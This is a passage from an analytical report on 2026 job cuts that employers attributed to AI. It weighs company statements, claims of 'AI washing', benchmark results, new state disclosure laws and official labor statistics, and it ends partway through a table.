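In the same message, Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, rejected the phrase "AI replaces people" as a description of the company's approach, but wrote that it would be "disingenuous" to deny that AI changes how many roles the company needs in some areas. More than 900 of the 1,600 eliminated positions were in software research and development, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026). Programming is among the work AI can do most readily, so Atlassian may also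 have made some of the cuts because automation let a smaller team do the work.

The engineering cuts are surprising because Cannon-Brookes had earlier predicted more hiring. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) reports that he had said creating technology is "not output-bound" and that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years. In effect, he was predicting that demand for software would absorb the extra output of more efficient engineers. Atlassian's cloud revenue was growing by more than 25% a year at the time of the cuts, which is about the sales growth needed to keep all ten translators employed. His five-year prediction may still come true, but growing demand did not prevent the cuts in March.

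Job cuts at Autodesk, a design software company, show how a secondary reason can become the headline. In *Organizational update to our employees* (2026), Autodesk's chief executive called the completion of a multi-year sales reorganization the "primary driver" of the cuts. He listed reinvestment in AI and the company's cloud products second, and denied that the cuts were "an effort to replace people with AI". Schnitger Corp's *Autodesk to RIF 7% of staff* (2026) noted the same day that Autodesk's securities filing did not give replacement by AI as a reason either.

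Yet the headline of Reuters' *Autodesk cuts 7% of workforce to redirect investments to AI, cloud* (2026) led with the secondary reason. Months later, a Financial Times article in The Irish Times (2026) named Autodesk and Atlassian as companies moving investment toward AI. That is accurate but incomplete. Autodesk planned to reinvest part of the savings, but most of the cuts were in customer-facing sales teams and would fit better under restructuring than under AI.

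### Cuts made before AI does the work

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg that headlines about AI layoffs often claim more than the companies do. He paraphrased the companies as saying, "We expect that AI will cover this work," and added, "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping."

Cappelli made this point by early January 2026, before most of the year's AI-attributed cuts. It fits some of those cuts well, including the ones at Visa and Procter & Gamble. It fits only one of the four companies above, Block, and only in part. Benioff said AI was already doing the work, while Atlassian and Autodesk mainly talked about where they wanted to invest.

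A company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to save time may cut too many. Suppose the translation agency dismisses two people before its tool arrives because it expects to save 20% of the hours, but the tool saves only 10%. The 400 pages then take 360 hours. The eight remaining people can work only 320, so the agency needs one of the two back.

Some companies have had to rehire after cutting jobs because of AI. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants workers back* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes cases of this practice, which is nicknamed the "AI boomerang". The Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. Hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and health care also told the staffing firm Robert Half that they had hired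 people for jobs that were the same as, or similar to, those eliminated in AI-linked cuts.

Bussewitz's other main example, Ford, is weaker evidence about layoffs. The carmaker hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected, but this doesn't show that Ford had dismissed engineers because of those tools.

Nobody knows how common these reversals are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that companies do not always publicize them. Even if a company does not rehire, AI may not have taken over the work, because the remaining staff may be working longer hours or leaving things undone. Betsy Summers of the research firm Forrester said that employers often overlook what people do beyond their job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. A company may not notice that this work is missing until months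 after the cuts.

### Whether AI could have done the work

The objection that AI isn't good enough to do the work, which skeptics sometimes raise against AI-attributed job cuts, is much weaker now than it was in the autumn of 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The best agent completed 2.5% of them when the test appeared in October 2025. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

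The test has 240 projects, 230 of which are private and used for scoring. An agent receives the same written brief and files that a human professional worked from, and trained evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The agent gets credit only if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The professionals needed an average of 28.9 hours per project, but half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. On the 230 private projects, the two scores correspond to about 6 and 95 successes.

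The improvement is large enough to change whether it makes sense to give an agent whole projects. Suppose an employee has ten projects of 29 hours each, totaling 290 hours. The employee has an AI agent attempt every project, spends three hours checking each result, and redoes the failures from scratch. With a success rate of 2.5%, the agent saves about 7 hours of work but adds 30 hours of checking. With a success rate of 41.3%, it saves about 120 hours for the same amount of checking, so the employee's total hours fall by 31%.

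A 31% fall would be enough to allow a smaller team, but the employee's job still exists. The agent fails on most projects, and someone has to find out which ones. The saving could be smaller if the agent succeeds mainly on short projects, because a few long ones account for much of the total time. It could be larger because an employee can often repair a failed attempt rather than start again.

The projects also differ from jobs in ways that favor the agent. Each comes with a complete brief and all the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to find out what a customer or manager wants, and has to deal with the consequences if the result is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require physical work or interaction with other people. The score is therefore weak evidence about the support jobs at Salesforce, where talking to customers is most of the work.

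The index is also an imperfect guide to the programming jobs at Block and Atlassian. It excludes back-end development, the programming of the servers and databases behind a website or app, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their platform. Mazeika and colleagues also deliberately included much work outside software, research and writing, three areas where AI already performed relatively well. AI may therefore be better at the work of these companies' engineers than its score suggests.

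Even if AI can do the work, a particular company may also not be using it that way. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that the companies announcing these cuts were "automating a lot of work". Higher benchmark scores wouldn't provide that evidence. An employer could provide it by publishing how much of its work AI does, as Benioff did for support conversations.

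Employers announced the April 2026 cuts about halfway between the two results, when the best available models were better than those of October 2025 but Claude Fable 5.2 did not yet exist. The score of 41.3% makes it more plausible that employers who expected AI to take over work later will be right, but it cannot show that AI could do that work in April.

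## Whether employers blame AI for cuts made for other reasons

Some employers almost certainly blame AI for cuts they made mainly for other reasons, which critics call AI washing, but nobody has measured how often this happens. The critics' best evidence is that executives have a motive, because they would often rather talk about new technology than about weak sales or their own mistakes. The Challenger count mostly relies on the reasons they give. The evidence that AI washing explains most of the cuts attributed to AI is much weaker, and some employers have reasons to hide AI's role.

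### What counts as AI washing

The term "AI-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how good a product is for the environment. By 2024, US regulators were using it for companies that overstated the AI in what they sold. By February 2026, people were also applying it to layoffs. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) used it for false claims that AI was behind a company's job cuts. A week later, *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) reported that the research firm Forrester was using it more broadly, to also include layoffs that companies make too early because they expect AI to save work.

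Suppose an insurer cuts 500 jobs in its claims department and names AI as the reason. At least three different things could have happened.

| What happened | Is it AI washing? | Cuts that AI caused |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer lost customers and would have cut all 500 jobs anyway | Yes | 0 |
| Executives expected software to handle the claims, but it could not | Only in Forrester's broader sense | None through work it took over, though the forecast led to all 500 |
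| The loss of customers cost 300 jobs, and new software allowed the insurer to cut 200 more | Yes, if the insurer named only AI | 200 |

An outsider can't easily tell a false explanation from a bad forecast, because the difference is what the executives believed when they made the cuts. When Klarna rehired customer service staff, it showed that the company had expected too much of its chatbot, not that it had lied. Peter Cappelli's complaint that companies cut jobs hoping AI would do the work is also about forecasts.

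Even if the insurer in the last row truthfully named both causes, Challenger, Gray & Christmas might record all 500 cuts under AI.

Other trackers handle mixed causes differently. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that SkillSyncer had recorded 267 layoff events by July 1, 2026, and classed AI or automation as an explicitly cited contributing cause in 56% of them. Challenger's AI share for the first half of the year was 23%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SkillSyncer's is a share of events and Challenger's is a share of jobs, but a looser test of AI's involvement usually produces a higher share.

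### The argument and the people who make it

The argument that the AI-attributed total is too high has four steps:

1. Employers gain something by naming AI.
2. Nobody checks the reason they give.
3. Other causes, such as over-hiring, weak demand, tariffs and restructuring, explain the cuts.
4. The total therefore overstates how many jobs AI has cost.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told CNBC-TV18 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on February 19, 2026, that "there's some AI washing" by companies blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He said there was also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs" (Fortune, 2026), but he did not know the proportions. Odisha Bytes' *Some Firms Using AI As Excuse For Lay Offs* (2026) reports that he expected AI's real impact on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years, and that he expected people to find new kinds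 of work.

Altman's remark is hard to interpret because, as the head of an AI company, he has commercial reasons both to play down the jobs his products eliminate and to promote what they can do.

The date also limits what the remark can support, because Altman spoke before March, the first month in which AI led Challenger's list. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research center, made her criticism in early February, and Forrester was already using the term by then. They were responding to a period in which employers had cited AI for about 5% of announced cuts. Carl-Benedikt Frey, whose doubts the Financial Times published in August, is the only one of these skeptics known to have commented after the spring surge.

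### What employers gain by naming AI

Gimbel says blaming AI lets executives avoid admitting failure. She told Rogelberg that no chief executive would announce layoffs by saying, "Hi, I'm a really bad CEO," and confessing to having misjudged the economy for years. It is easier to say that the world is changing and the company must prepare for the future. The consultancy Oxford Economics made a similar point in January, saying it suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story".

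However, the speech Gimbel imagines for this chief executive is about "rightsizing" the company and investing, and doesn't mention AI. Challenger would probably record such a speech as restructuring, so this kind of evasion adds to the AI total only when executives also link the cuts to AI.

Frey thinks companies are motivated less by embarrassment than by a wish to "impress" investors. He told the Financial Times, in the article in The Irish Times, that this was why they had announced many of the cuts, and that he did not think automation was "the key story". His view fits companies that sell AI, such as Salesforce, particularly well, because they can use their own layoffs to advertise their products.

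If naming AI impresses investors, share prices should rise after companies do it. Shares in Block and the network equipment maker Cisco did rise sharply after the companies announced their plans. But a Financial Times analysis of a year of AI-related job cuts found that the company's share price rose the next day after fewer than half of the announcements. Over the following 30 trading days, about six weeks, the companies' shares trailed the Nasdaq stock index by almost 10%.

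These results are good evidence that citing AI for job cuts does not reliably raise a company's share price. Share prices rise on roughly half of all days anyway, so a success rate below half is no better than chance. The results are weaker evidence about why executives cite AI, because executives decide what to say before they know how investors will react. A few prominent successes like Block's could persuade other companies to give the same explanation even if it usually fails.

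Executives also care how shares react to blaming AI compared with giving another reason, which the Financial Times analysis does not measure. Suppose a software company's shares would fall 8% if it blamed layoffs on weak sales, but only 3% if it blamed AI. The Financial Times would count the AI announcement as one without a rise, although blaming AI reduced the fall by five percentage points. Gimbel describes this situation, in which a company that didn't blame AI would have to admit to problems of its own.

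The Irish Times notes that many of the layoffs were at software companies whose shares had already fallen in an AI-driven selloff, and these companies might have trailed the Nasdaq even without layoffs. A better test would be to compare them with similar companies that cut a similar share of their staff but gave another reason.

### Whether anyone checks the reason

Employers can exaggerate AI's role in a press release or a podcast at little risk, because Challenger, Gray & Christmas mostly accepts the reasons they give.

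Companies have to be more careful in documents they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because US law penalizes companies that mislead investors about important facts. Oracle told the SEC on June 22, 2026, that its use of AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to National Law Review. The same filing showed that Oracle's staff fell from 162,000 to 141,000 over the fiscal year.

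Oracle's statement is better evidence than a remark on a podcast, but Oracle made it separately from the headcount figures and did not say how many of the 21,000 jobs were lost because of AI. A former Oracle strategist told the Financial Times that the company had pressured staff to use AI tools, and that she believed they were training their replacement. She is in a legal dispute with Oracle, which did not respond to the newspaper.

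Legal liability mainly deters statements that someone could prove false. A company that says AI "contributed" to a layoff will usually have some AI project to point to, so even a strict regulator would have trouble showing the statement was false.

### Whether other causes explain the cuts

Gimbel listed falling immigration, tariffs, uncertainty about government policy, over-hiring during the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, all of which can lead to layoffs. Employers cited tariffs for only 331 cuts from January through July 2026, but that is weak evidence against her, since she argues that executives prefer not to admit such problems.

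Two large employers that could have blamed AI for job cuts gave other reasons. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted that AI would lead to job losses, but he blamed the company's 14,000 cuts in October 2025 on "culture" and too many layers of management. Amazon also had another reason to save money, because it was planning to spend more than $200 billion on data centers and other investments in 2026, 60% more than the year before. ASML, a Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced AI chips, announced 1,700 cuts in January after a year of 16% sales growth. It said it was acting "at a moment of strength" and wanted to remove inefficient layers.

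Zillman quotes Chris Martin, a researcher at the job site Glassdoor, who described such layoffs at healthy companies as partly a "hangover" from the hot labor market of a few years ago. That supports the skeptics' list of causes, but not the claim that companies blame AI to hide those causes, because Amazon and ASML stated them openly.

As a rough test, if employers were only relabeling cuts they would have made anyway, AI-attributed cuts would rise and total cuts would stay about the same. This is close to what happened in the economy as a whole. Employers cited AI for 49,135 cuts in the first four months of 2026, compared with at most 10,375 a year earlier, while announced cuts outside government fell by 10%.

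But that fall came from retail. In technology, the industry that cited AI most, total cuts rose by a third, and relabeling cuts can't increase their total. The older causes on Gimbel's list are unlikely to explain the increase, since the hiring boom and the Federal Reserve's rate increases had both ended by 2023. AI tools, the cost of AI investment and the fall in software share prices fit the timing better, but only the tools could have taken over anyone's work.

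Some employers that cited AI, such as Dow and Block, also had other reasons to cut jobs, but their public statements don't show how many of those jobs they would have kept without AI.

### How much false labelling would change the April result

In April, employers attributed 8,578 more job cuts to AI than to cost-cutting. If 4,290 of the AI-attributed cuts, or 20%, had really been ordinary cost-cutting, cost-cutting would have ranked first. It is also one of the reasons employers would be most likely to disguise.

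Mislabeling would have to be much more common to explain the growth since 2025. Employers attributed about 2.6 times as many cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Even if every 2025 attribution was correct, more than three-fifths of those in 2026 would have to be false for AI's true total not to have grown. Altman's "some AI washing" could therefore account for AI's first place in April without explaining the increase over the year.

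The skeptics' conclusion also holds only if false AI labels outnumber cuts that AI caused but employers attributed to something else. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett sees boards ordering managers to automate "vast swathes" of customer service jobs, according to The Irish Times. Her account is consistent with her firm's warning about AI washing, since both can be happening at different companies. But some of the companies automating jobs may prefer not to say so.

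### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

Employers gave other reasons, or none, for 79% of the cuts they announced from January through November 2026. Most would probably have named AI if doing so benefited them and had no drawbacks. The AI share also jumped from 3% in October to 28% in November, and the incentive to name AI can hardly have changed that much in a month.

In the Challenger, Gray & Christmas release of the July figures, Andy Challenger said that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". He gave this as the reason companies had moved from hedging to citing AI aggressively. The appeal to investors could explain that shift, but the risk of losing staff should make companies hedge more. His account works if employers had come to care more about investors than about recruitment, which is plausible when few companies are hiring.

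UPS had tried to satisfy both audiences in early 2024. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history, according to Fortune (2024). For example, she said salespeople could write proposals without asking pricing experts. In what Fortune called an "AI two-step", a spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly connected it to the layoffs.

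Employers can also use AI to shrink their workforce by hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that she did not find the big layoff announcements credible. Yet she believes AI is behind much of the decline in hiring, because companies can do a little more with the people they have. If she is right, the AI-attributed total overstates the layoffs caused by AI and leaves out its larger effect on jobs through reduced hiring.

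In a June 2026 Gallup poll cited by National Law Review, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason. This is weak evidence that employers blame AI for cuts made for other reasons, because Gallup could have found much the same result if every AI label was accurate. From January through May, employers attributed an average of about 17,500 cuts a month to AI, or about 1% of the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge each month, most of whom never appear in the Challenger count. Workers also depend on what their employers tell them, and Gallup warned that its figure might miss restructuring that AI made possible.

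### What employers tell New York State

Employers that file WARN notices in New York must explain a layoff to the government rather than to investors. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's Department of Labor to collect more information in these notices, and the department changed its form that March. The form now has a checkbox for employers to mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to National Law Review. Employers that mark it must name the technology.

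No employer had marked the box after about a year. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that the state had by then received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. On December 3, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that there had still been no notices citing AI. But the article described this as the result for the year since the change and gave no new total, so it may be based on the earlier count.

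Skeptics can read the zero as a sign that companies blame AI when talking to investors but drop the claim when they have to answer to a state agency. Employers hiding AI's role could also produce a zero. To decide between these explanations, one would need to find a company that publicly blamed AI for layoffs in New York and then left the box empty for the same layoffs.

The timing weakens both readings, because most of the first year came before AI rose to the top of the Challenger list. In the twelve months to February 2026, employers nationwide attributed only 5% to 6% of announced cuts to AI. At that rate, about 1,400 to 1,700 of the 28,300 New York workers would have lost their jobs in cuts attributed to AI. Since a few large companies account for most such cuts nationally, New York could have had few or none by chance.

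New York's rules also leave out many layoffs. They apply to private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). A layoff that does not close a site generally counts only if it affects at least 25 full-time workers who make up a third of the staff there, or at least 250 workers. Dismissing 100 people from an office of 1,000 meets neither test, and Montefiore's 12 nursing cuts were also too few.

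The zero is also suspicious because the question covers any automation that contributed to a layoff, a much lower bar than AI being the main cause. It would be surprising if ordinary software or machinery had contributed to none of the layoffs in 750 notices. Some employers probably leave the box empty without much thought. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. A bill introduced in January 2026, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would add a disclosure requirement to the state's WARN law.

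Surveys avoid some of these problems, because a company gains little by impressing the people who run them. In August 2025, the New York Fed asked businesses in and around New York how AI had affected their workforces. AI use had risen noticeably over the year, but very few firms reported layoffs because of it. They were more likely to retrain staff, and some had cut back on hiring. The survey supports the claim that AI layoffs were rare in the region at the time better than the checkbox does. But it predates that autumn's rise in AI-attributed cuts, and the firms expected more AI layoffs later.

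### New disclosure laws and bills

Andy Challenger expects regulation to make employers "even more careful in their announcements", which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. So far there is no clear sign that employers have become more careful. AI-attributed cuts were low in October, the month after California passed the most detailed disclosure law, but they had already fallen in August, and they rose again in November.

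| Measure | What employers must report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York WARN form | Whether technology or automation contributed to a layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs in a WARN notice are connected to AI or other technological change | In effect since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Details of layoffs that AI or automation substantially caused | Signed September 30, 2026; takes effect in 2027 |
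| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of AI's effects on jobs and hours | Passed by the legislature in June 2026; governor's deadline is the end of the year |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, for a public report | Introduced in both houses of Congress |

California's law matters most for the Challenger figures, because employers there announced about a fifth of all US cuts in the first seven months of 2026. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the law applies when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating positions. The employer must then report how many layoffs are due to the technology, which occupations they affect, what work the technology will take over and what type of system it is. The notice must have a heading that identifies it as a "technology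 displacement", and the state will publish quarterly totals.

Those details would make false claims riskier and easier to examine. The law seems to cover layoffs made before the automation happens, since employers must describe work that "will be automated". But the required details would exclude many of the cuts that Challenger records under AI. A company that dismisses people to pay for data centers, rather than to automate their jobs, could truthfully blame AI spending in public and file an ordinary notice with the state. The state's totals and Challenger's could therefore differ widely even if every employer were honest.

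Employers will still have to judge whether AI's part was "substantial", and the law adds no new penalty for getting this wrong. The size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* by Littler, a law firm that advises employers. Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

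Lawmakers also removed a requirement that would have addressed Simon's point about hiring. Earlier versions of the bill would have made employers notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). The final law requires only a state report on the subject by January 2028.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded companies, and other businesses with more than 50 employees, to estimate each year how many workers they had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $500 a day. Giella's December survey of state rules did not include the bill. Hochul had not signed it by August 27, when its sponsors and several unions urged her to (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of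 AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). If she signs it, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027.

Critics of the act doubt that employers can answer the questions. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive without directly replacing them, so companies' answers would be inconsistent. The act asks about displacement due to AI "in whole or in part", so if two companies were in the position of the insurer that cuts 300 jobs because it lost customers and 200 because of software, one might report 200 and the other 500. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law suggested that the state get data on AI use from AI developers instead. That would avoid relying on employers' explanations, but usage data wouldn't show why a company dismissed anyone.

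Under the federal bill, both companies and government agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

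## Whether other labor-market data show the same thing

Official data show no wave of job losses in 2026. Layoffs stayed near historic lows, and unemployment was lower in November than in April. But the cuts that employers attributed to AI were too few, compared with ordinary turnover, to show up in national statistics. The best evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns young people starting their careers, and the Challenger count doesn't include people who were never hired.

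### April's AI-attributed cuts in proportion

US employers laid off or discharged 1,667,000 people in April 2026, according to JOLTS tables that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in September. April's 21,490 AI-attributed cuts equal 1.3% of that total, and all 83,387 announced cuts equal 5%. In May, when AI-attributed cuts peaked, they equaled 2.2% of layoffs. April's AI-attributed cuts equal about one for every 7,600 of the 163.6 million people who had jobs in November.

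These percentages only give a sense of scale. Subtracting 21,490 from 1,667,000 would not give the number of layoffs unrelated to AI, because the two figures measure different things. The April edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (JOLTS, 2026) counts people who leave voluntarily as quits and people who retire as other separations, so a buyout can raise Challenger's total without adding to JOLTS layoffs. JOLTS also covers only workplaces in the United States. The timing differs too, as the cuts at Dell and Procter & Gamble show.

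The JOLTS figure is also an estimate, from a sample of about 21,000 workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered the April number by 25,000 a month after first publishing it, according to the May edition of its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). That revision is larger than April's AI total of 21,490 cuts. Total layoffs would have had to change by at least 237,000 between March and April for the change to be statistically significant, according to the bureau's *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). That is 11 times the number of AI-attributed cuts, so the survey could not have distinguished an increase of 21,490 layoffs from sampling error.

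### The official figures from April to November

Employers added 115,000 jobs in April, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm payroll employment edged up 115,000 in April 2026* (2026), and the unemployment rate was 4.3%. The bureau's newest jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), came out on December 4. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) includes the newest JOLTS figures, which are for October.

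| Official measure | April 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Change in payroll jobs | +115,000 | −6,000 (November) |
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% | 4.0% (November) |
| Layoffs and discharges, share of employment | 1.0% | 1.0% (October) |
| Hires, share of employment | 3.3% | 3.4% (October) |
| Job openings, share of filled and unfilled jobs | 4.6% | 4.6% (October) |

The November loss of 6,000 jobs surprised forecasters, who had expected a gain of about 80,000. The bureau had also reported a loss of 23,000 for July. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists found it hard to reconcile the November figures with other indicators. Small monthly changes in payrolls deserve little weight. When the bureau released the November figures, it cut its estimate for September from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000, a revision larger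 than the AI-attributed total for any month. Over the twelve months before November, employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month.

Initial claims for unemployment benefits point more clearly to few layoffs. They had already reached their lowest weekly level since 1969 in July, and ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) reported another low on December 3. The workforce was about half as large in 1969, so claims are now much rarer per worker. Thomas Simons, an economist at the investment bank Jefferies, cautioned that adjustments for Thanksgiving may have affected the figure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969* (2026). The four-week average, which smooths out some of this effect, was 194,000, down from a peak of 250,750 in June 2023, according to Brown's *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (2026).

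### How large a displacement the national figures could reveal

Skeptics use figures like these to argue that AI is not displacing workers on a large scale. They reason that such displacement would show up in layoffs, unemployment or productivity, and that it hasn't shown up in any of them.

Whether the first part of this argument holds depends on what counts as large. The 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI from January through November 2026 equal 0.08% of the labor force. Even if each cut had cost someone in the United States a job and that person was still looking for work, the cuts would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the unemployment rate. Low unemployment therefore cannot show that Challenger's AI total is too high.

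If 1% of all jobs were displaced in a year, that would be about 1.6 million jobs, or 136,000 a month. If this happened through layoffs, it would raise the monthly JOLTS layoff figure by about 8%. The increase might not be clear in a single month's data but would probably be clear over a year. If most of the displaced workers remained out of work, unemployment would also rise noticeably.

The national figures are thus good evidence against displacement of that size through layoffs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20%, according to SIEPR. Nothing close to that has happened, though the 2026 data cannot refute his forecast.

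### Whether layoffs and unemployment have stayed low

Layoffs fell over the year in which AI became a leading reason for announced cuts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026) lists 1,641,000 layoffs and discharges for September 2026, down from 1,816,000 a year earlier. This is a net change, so AI could have caused 30,000 more layoffs a month while layoffs for other reasons fell by 205,000.

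AI-attributed cuts should be easier to see at the largest workplaces. At workplaces with at least 1,000 employees, employers laid off 135,000 people in June and 130,000 in July, about the same as the 136,000 in July 2025. Employers had attributed 52,608 cuts to AI in May and June. If they had carried out half of these at such workplaces in June and July, layoffs there would have been about 13,000 a month higher. The figures show no such rise, but they are not precise enough to rule it out. A large company may also spread its cuts across many small offices or make them abroad.

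Unemployment fell between November 2025 and November 2026 because fewer people were working or looking for work, not because more people had jobs. The unemployment rate went from 4.5% to 4.0%, and the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000. Over the same period, the labor force shrank by about a million, and the number of people with jobs went from 163.8 million to 163.6 million.

There is little sign that displaced workers have given up looking for work and so dropped out of the unemployment rate. The bureau counted only 328,000 discouraged workers in November, people who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. The number of people who had been unemployed for less than five weeks was 623,000 lower than a year earlier, which also fits a low rate of job loss.

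Unemployment also has not risen faster among the workers whose tasks AI can do most readily. SIEPR divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Since 2022, the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. This comparison is more informative than the national rate because a recession or a rise in interest rates would affect both groups. But it provides little information about people who have not yet had a job in an exposed occupation.

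Unemployment among people aged 25 and over with a college degree fell from 2.9% in November 2025 to 2.4% a year later. That is evidence against large job losses among experienced office workers, but the figure excludes most new graduates because it leaves out everyone under 25.

### Productivity and the time it takes to rise

In January 2026, Oxford Economics noted that productivity growth was generally not accelerating and called the evidence of job losses due to AI "patchy", according to The Irish Times.

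As at the translation agency, output per person rises if AI takes over the work of people who leave, but does not necessarily rise if a company cuts jobs only to pay for AI. Slow productivity growth is therefore stronger evidence against widespread job replacement than against cuts that move money to AI.

Productivity can also lag behind the use of a new technology. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies had bought computers, but they also needed new software, training and ways of organizing work, and the gains did not appear clearly until the late 1990s. SIEPR notes that productivity can even fall at first, because employees spend time on the changeover instead of on production.

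This lag weakens the skeptics' argument less than it might seem. If AI is not yet saving much work, it is probably not replacing many workers either, though companies may still have cut jobs in the hope of later savings. The lag mainly limits how well today's figures can predict future job losses.

Layoff figures also lag behind announcements, and severance pay can further delay claims for benefits. But by November, seven months after the April announcements, many of the cuts had had time to take effect, so delay no longer convincingly explains why layoffs and claims remained low. Delay is still a good reason to expect little effect on the figures so far from plans with deadlines several years away.

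### Job losses in a few industries

A large change in one industry may not show up in national totals. Federal employment fell by 348,000, or 11.5%, between October 2024 and April 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is more than twice the AI-attributed total for the first eleven months of 2026. Yet the national layoff rate was 1.1% in both July and September 2025, and federal agencies laid off only about 9,000 people in each of those months. Much of the decline probably came from resignation offers, retirements and unfilled vacancies.

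In May, CBS News cited the economist Ed Yardeni on layoffs in professional and business services, which were 150,000 higher in March than a year earlier. The sector includes programmers, consultants, lawyers and accountants, so AI is a plausible cause. But it also includes temporary-help agencies, security guards and cleaners, whose work current AI is much less able to do.

In the Challenger data, employers in all industries attributed 15,341 cuts to AI in March, equal to only about a tenth of the increase. AI could have caused more layoffs than employers acknowledged, but something else may have caused most of the increase.

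The increase also did not last. Layoffs in the sector were 446,000 in July, only 23,000 more than a year earlier, and 419,000 in September, 29,000 fewer than a year earlier. The later data make Yardeni's figure much weaker evidence of a continuing AI effect, though it was a good reason to investigate in May.

The evidence is somewhat stronger in the information sector, which includes software publishers, media and telecommunications companies. The sector had 55,000 layoffs in April, or 2.0% of its employment, twice the national rate. Layoffs fell to 38,000 in July but rose to 46,000 in September, compared with 38,000 a year earlier. The Yale Budget Lab found that layoffs in the sector had been rising since December 2025 but could not link the increase directly to AI, according to The Irish Times.

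An increase of 8,000 layoffs in the information sector is less than half a percent of all US layoffs, too small to rule out using the national total. The sector is also a poor match for Challenger's technology category. Official statistics classify workplaces by what they do, so jobs at a computer manufacturer or an online retailer's warehouse are counted in other sectors.

### Fewer hires instead of more layoffs

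Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs described AI as "enabling" much of the decline in hiring, which does not rule out other causes. For example, a company may stop hiring because it is worried about sales, and AI may help its existing staff handle the work for longer than they otherwise could.

Her view exposes a gap in the skeptics' argument. When a company leaves a position empty, nobody loses a job, so no layoff appears in JOLTS. A graduate who would have filled it may be working in a café or unemployed, and unemployed people with no recent job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits.

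The national hiring rate, which was 3.4% in both April 2025 and October 2026, supports Simon only modestly. The figures by sector are more interesting. The table compares hires in the three sectors with the most office work to hires in the rest of the economy.

| Hires | April 2025 | April 2026 | Change | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
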